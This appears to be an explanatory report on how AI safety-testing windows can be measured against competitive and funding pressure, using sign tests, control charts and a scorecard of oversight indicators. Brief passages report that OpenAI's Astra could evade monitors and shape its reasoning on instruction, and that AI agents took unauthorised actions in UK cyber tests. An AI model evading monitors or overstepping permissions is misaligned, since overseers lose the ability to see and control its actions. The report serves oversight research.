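To prove that the plan came first, the team can file a hash of it with an outsider, as annawang proposes for model checkpoints. Any later edit would change the hash. The team should also keep dated copies of its sources, since these may change. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions on three dates in the month of release, including a correction to the scores on a health test.

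### Finding pressure that varies

Total spending on AI rises for all developers at once, so the team can't use it to compare quiet months with busy ones. The team needs events that affect developers at different times, such as a funding round, a share offering or a rival's launch. It should record money and competition separately because their effects could offset each other, as the effects of cash and demand could at metal mines.

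Public launch dates can give a misleading picture of competitive pressure because a developer may know about a rival's model before its release. Suppose a release counts as pressured when a rival has launched a model in the previous 30 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later, so this rule would count Mythos 5.1 as pressure on Astra but not the reverse. Yet OpenAI had been discussing Astra publicly since early August, so Anthropic had reason to expect it. It would be fairer to count from the day a rival's model becomes public knowledge.

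### Matching releases

Each pair should have the same developer, the same tester and upgrades of similar size. Size is the hardest of these to judge. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, they read scores of 145 for Opus 4.5 and 152 for Opus 4.6, a difference of 7 points. In its September system card, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, a difference of little more than 1 point, with margins of error several points wide.

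UK AISI's testing windows for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 are a poor match because a small upgrade may need less testing. The plan could require the two steps in a pair to be within 3 points of each other. Both scores used to calculate a step should come from the same document, since Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds models.

Suppose the team finds ten matched pairs. The numbers below are invented, and in each pair the pressured release came later.

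| Pair | Quiet month (business days) | Under pressure | Under pressure, if testing had become 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| **Shorter than in the quiet month** | | **8 of 10** | **5 of 10** |

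### Testing the ten pairs

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each change. If pressure made no difference, each window would be as likely to lengthen as to shorten, like a coin toss, and ten windows would have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Exactly eight windows shorten in 45 of these outcomes, nine windows in 10 outcomes, and all ten windows in 1 outcome. The probability that eight or more would shorten by chance is therefore 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5 percent.

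If pressure had no effect, at least eight of the ten pairs would still show a shorter window under pressure about 5.5 percent of the time. That just misses the customary 5 percent limit, which would take nine pairs. This figure isn't the probability that pressure has no effect. To estimate that probability, the team has to say what it believed beforehand and how large an effect it expected. If it started at even odds and expected pressure to shorten seven windows in ten, a result of eight in ten would raise its confidence in the effect to about 84 percent.

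Even if pressure shortened 70 percent of windows, the team would see eight or more shortened windows in only 38 percent of ten-pair studies. It would need about 40 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of a result that passes the 5 percent limit.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, but releases often aren't. One manager may set the testing schedule for two models at once. If the ten pairs came from five such decisions, each covering two pairs, the eight shortened windows would reflect only four of five decisions. A result of four or more out of five would occur by chance in 6 of 32 cases, or 19 percent, and the team's confidence would rise only to about 70 percent. The team should count decisions instead of pairs where it can identify them, and use each window in only one pair so that one unusually long test doesn't affect two results.

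### Adjusting for automation, new laws and missing windows

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on automation. If testing had become 1.5 times as fast, only five of the ten windows would still be effectively shorter, and five or more would be shorter by chance 62 percent of the time. The original result holds only if testing sped up by less than a quarter. Nobody knows the true speedup, so the team should publish this threshold with its result. It can also look for pairs in which the quiet release came later. In those pairs, automation would lengthen the effective window in the quiet month, making it easier to mistake faster testing for an effect of pressure. Including pairs in both orders lets the team estimate the effects of automation and pressure separately.

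A day of testing can also become less informative. In one set of tests, OpenAI told its models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.1 percent. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. A tester who relies on a model's reasoning may therefore need longer with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

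New laws can hide an effect of the boom on safety margins. Anthropic now engages external evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules. METR's two evaluation windows of 10 business days in September 2026 came a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The windows might have been shorter without those laws, so the team should compare releases that were subject to the same rules.

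When windows are missing, the team can calculate the result twice, once assuming they all shortened and once assuming none did. If two more matched pairs had unpublished windows, the count would be 8 out of 12 if neither had shortened and 10 if both had. Chance alone would produce a count of at least 8 19 percent of the time, and at least 10 only 2 percent of the time. The verdict would depend on two numbers that the developer chose not to publish, so the team should ask for them before reaching a conclusion.

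Before collecting more data, the team can also state which results would change its conclusion. It might accept the hypothesis if at least nine of the next ten adjusted pairs shorten, drop it if five or fewer do, and otherwise keep collecting. If the true rate of shortening were seven in ten, five or fewer pairs would still shorten about 15 percent of the time, so this rule would sometimes clear developers wrongly.

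### Applying the test to real windows

The published windows that miclchen collected, and later ones from system cards and METR's reports, don't yet provide ten matched pairs. The best available substitute is to compare each window with the previous published one for the same tester and developer. This tests whether windows are shrinking over time, but not whether pressure shrinks them.

| Tester and developer | Shorter | Longer | Same | Chance of at least this many shorter |
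|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| METR, Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 2 | 77% |

The sign test leaves out the windows that stayed the same. Three of the remaining seven shortened. If windows were equally likely to shorten or lengthen, at least three of seven would shorten 77 percent of the time. Including the two missing METR windows, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, would put that figure somewhere from 50 to 91 percent, depending on how long they were, so the test still wouldn't show that windows tend to shorten.

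None of the three series has enough changes to show a trend at the 5 percent level. If cuts and increases were equally likely, all three of UK AISI's changes would be cuts 1 time in 8. A series needs at least five changes, all in the same direction, to bring that chance below 5 percent.

The clearest cut, from three days to none for Mythos 5.1, may also have had a cause other than haste. eWeek reported that UK AISI had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. Anthropic's restriction of the new model to American organisations is a weaker explanation than it seems, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

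### A control chart for continuing watch

A regulator that follows developers for years needs a method it can update after every release, such as the *control chart* used in factories. The regulator calculates the average window over a period it accepts as normal and the standard deviation, which measures how far windows typically fall from that average. It then plots each new window and investigates any below a warning level.

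Suppose the average window is 10 business days and the standard deviation is 2. A warning level two standard deviations below the average would be 6 days. If window lengths follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, about 2.3 percent will fall below that level by chance, so a regulator that tracks 20 windows a year would get a false warning roughly every two years. A level of 4 days would give a false warning about once in 740 windows, but it would also miss more real changes. If the average fell to 8 days, the regulator would wait about 6 releases on average to see a window below 6 days, and about 44 to see one below 4.

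A running total is better at catching slow drift. After each release, the regulator subtracts the window from 9 days and adds the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. The regulator investigates when the total passes 8. Windows of 8, 7, 8, 7, 8 and 7 days would bring the total to 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so the sixth release would trigger an investigation even though no window had fallen to the 6-day warning level. With the same average and standard deviation, this method gives a false alarm about once in 340 releases and detects a fall in the average to 8 days after about 8 releases.

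The existing data are too erratic for such a chart. METR's five published windows with OpenAI average about 10 business days and have a standard deviation of about 5. The warning level would be slightly below zero, so OpenAI could give METR no access without triggering a warning. Until a tester has perhaps 20 comparable windows with one developer, a fixed floor such as the European benchmark is more useful.

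### Separating money from capability

Suppose the average testing window falls from 12 business days to 8 over two years in which spending and model capability both rise steadily. The rise in spending could explain the whole drop, but so could the rise in capability, if stronger models arrived before testers were ready, or any mixture of the two. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that the boom caused the change, and more years of data wouldn't help while spending and capability keep rising together.

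A team can make progress by finding releases where the two diverge. It might sort windows into four groups, as in this invented example.

| Average window in business days | Small step in capability | Large step in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 10 | 8 |
| Month of high pressure | 7 | 5 |

Pressure removes three days in both columns, and a large step in capability removes two in both rows. The group for large steps in quiet months is the hardest to fill, because developers attract money and provoke rivals when their models improve sharply. Mythos Preview was a clear burst of capability. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's models had been improving about 2.7 times as fast as in their 2024–25 baseline. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as a single jump that raised the whole trend line without making later progress faster. If so, later releases should be easier to match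 by the size of the step.

Comparing testing windows over short intervals also helps identify the cause. A developer's models improve little in the three weeks before and after a rival's launch, so if its testing windows shorten just after the launch, competition is a more likely cause than model improvement. Internal test dates would help rule out a shortage of testers.

Share offerings allow a comparison between developers. Suppose one developer sells shares and its average window falls from 12 days to 8, while the average at a similar developer that sold none falls from 10 to 9 over the same months. If general progress in AI shortened both averages by one day, the offering shortened the first developer's by another three. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is an obvious candidate for this comparison, but the company announced three safety delays and began working with embedded evaluators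 in the same month, so a change in its windows after the sale could have several causes.

An externally imposed delay is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a developer allowed enough time for safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company limited the model's June launch to a small group of partners at the US government's request and planned a general release in the following weeks. An auditor could count the serious flaws that testers found during those extra weeks. A large number would suggest that OpenAI's original schedule left too little time for testing.

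### How the exercise can fail

Developers can change the published average without changing any test, by changing which windows they publish. Suppose half of all windows last 10 days and half last 4, for a true average of 7. If developers publish 90 percent of the long windows and 30 percent of the short ones, the published average is 8.5 days. If they later publish only 10 percent of the short ones, it rises to 9.4. The team should therefore track how much each developer discloses. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly compared the card's transparency and ease of checking with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google.

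Developers can also optimise for an indicator once it is public. The easiest way to lengthen an access window is to count it from the day testers receive an early checkpoint. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capability index, found that an early version of Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Testers would have learned little about the later version from a month with the early one. Counting the window from the day the developer files a hash of the exact model it will release would close this loophole.

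However, if an indicator counts only tests of the final model, developers get no credit for earlier tests, which may matter more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose during development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the incident support its point. This is a reason to keep recording the dates of both the early and final checkpoints.

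Embedded evaluators will also interrupt the record of access windows, because a tester who works inside a company all year has no access window in the old sense. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Once evaluators are embedded, the team should end the old series and start a new one, perhaps counting the days between the final checkpoint and its first ordinary use by staff.

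Companies can also get around rules based on speed by delaying a release. Under the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, a company crosses the line if its models improve at five times the baseline rate or faster, about 82 index points a year, over at least three months. A model that gains 30 points in 120 days is improving at 91 points a year, but if the company waits two more weeks to release it, the rate falls just below 82. An observer who saw only the release dates would mistake the delay for caution. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that companies could do this and suggest external audits.

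Keeping some indicators secret may not solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. When the test-makers hid their questions and scoring, the gap between benchmark scores and what customers actually got narrowed on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on 3. One of these was a medical test meant to reward mainly knowledge. Its hidden version gave more credit for reasoning, which the developers had already improved for other benchmarks, so their scores rose without any benefit to customers. The researchers set the scoring weights by hand and don't claim to predict real markets. Still, a secret indicator should measure the same thing as the public one.

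An average can hide one reckless developer. If four developers lengthen their windows from 10 days to 12 and a fifth cuts its own from 10 to 3, the average rises to 10.2, and a sign test counts only one shortened window out of five. The team should publish the shortest window as well as the average, and run a separate control chart for each developer.

The team can also mislead itself if it sees the data before choosing which dates to measure between. For example, METR's window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could be longer or shorter than its window for GPT-4.5, depending on which dates in METR's log the team uses.

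### The scorecard

The directions below are for early December 2026, and "thinner" and "wider" refer to the safety margin. The rows should not be added up, because several depend on the same events and a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in another.

| Indicator | Source | Reliability | Current direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's windows with OpenAI | METR's reports and system cards | Medium: dated, but the latest is missing | Wider until August 2025, then thinner; now unknown |
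| UK AISI's windows with Anthropic | System cards and press reports | Medium: few windows, and the cause of the last cut is unclear | Thinner until September 2026; testing seems to have resumed |
| METR's windows with Anthropic | METR's reports and system cards | Medium: one missing | Wider |
| Tests hard enough to show a limit | METR's reports and system cards | High: developers and testers both report the problem | Thinner, though OpenAI has replaced some worn-out tests |
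| Depth of outside access | Testers' reports and company agreements | Medium: companies control the terms | Wider |
| Ability to monitor a model's reasoning | OpenAI's system cards | Medium: the company's own tests | Thinner for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resistance to misuse | UK AISI's attacks and system cards | Medium: strongest for biological misuse | Wider where developers have invested |
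| Written safety rules | Successive versions of safety frameworks | High for wording, low for conduct | Mixed: looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| Delays made for safety | Company announcements | Low to medium: little outside confirmation | More frequent since August 2026 |
| Incidents per unit of use | Databases and company disclosures | Low: use and detection are mostly unknown | Unknown; the raw count is rising |
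| Staff warnings | Press reports and resignation statements | Low unless they name a test or a date | More warnings, but few specific claims |
| Hospitals' checks on predictive AI | American Hospital Association surveys | Medium: self-reported, and only to 2024 | Wider |
| Testing by US government adopters | Pentagon memo and federal AI inventory | Low: many blanks and changed definitions | Unknown; the Pentagon wants faster deployment |
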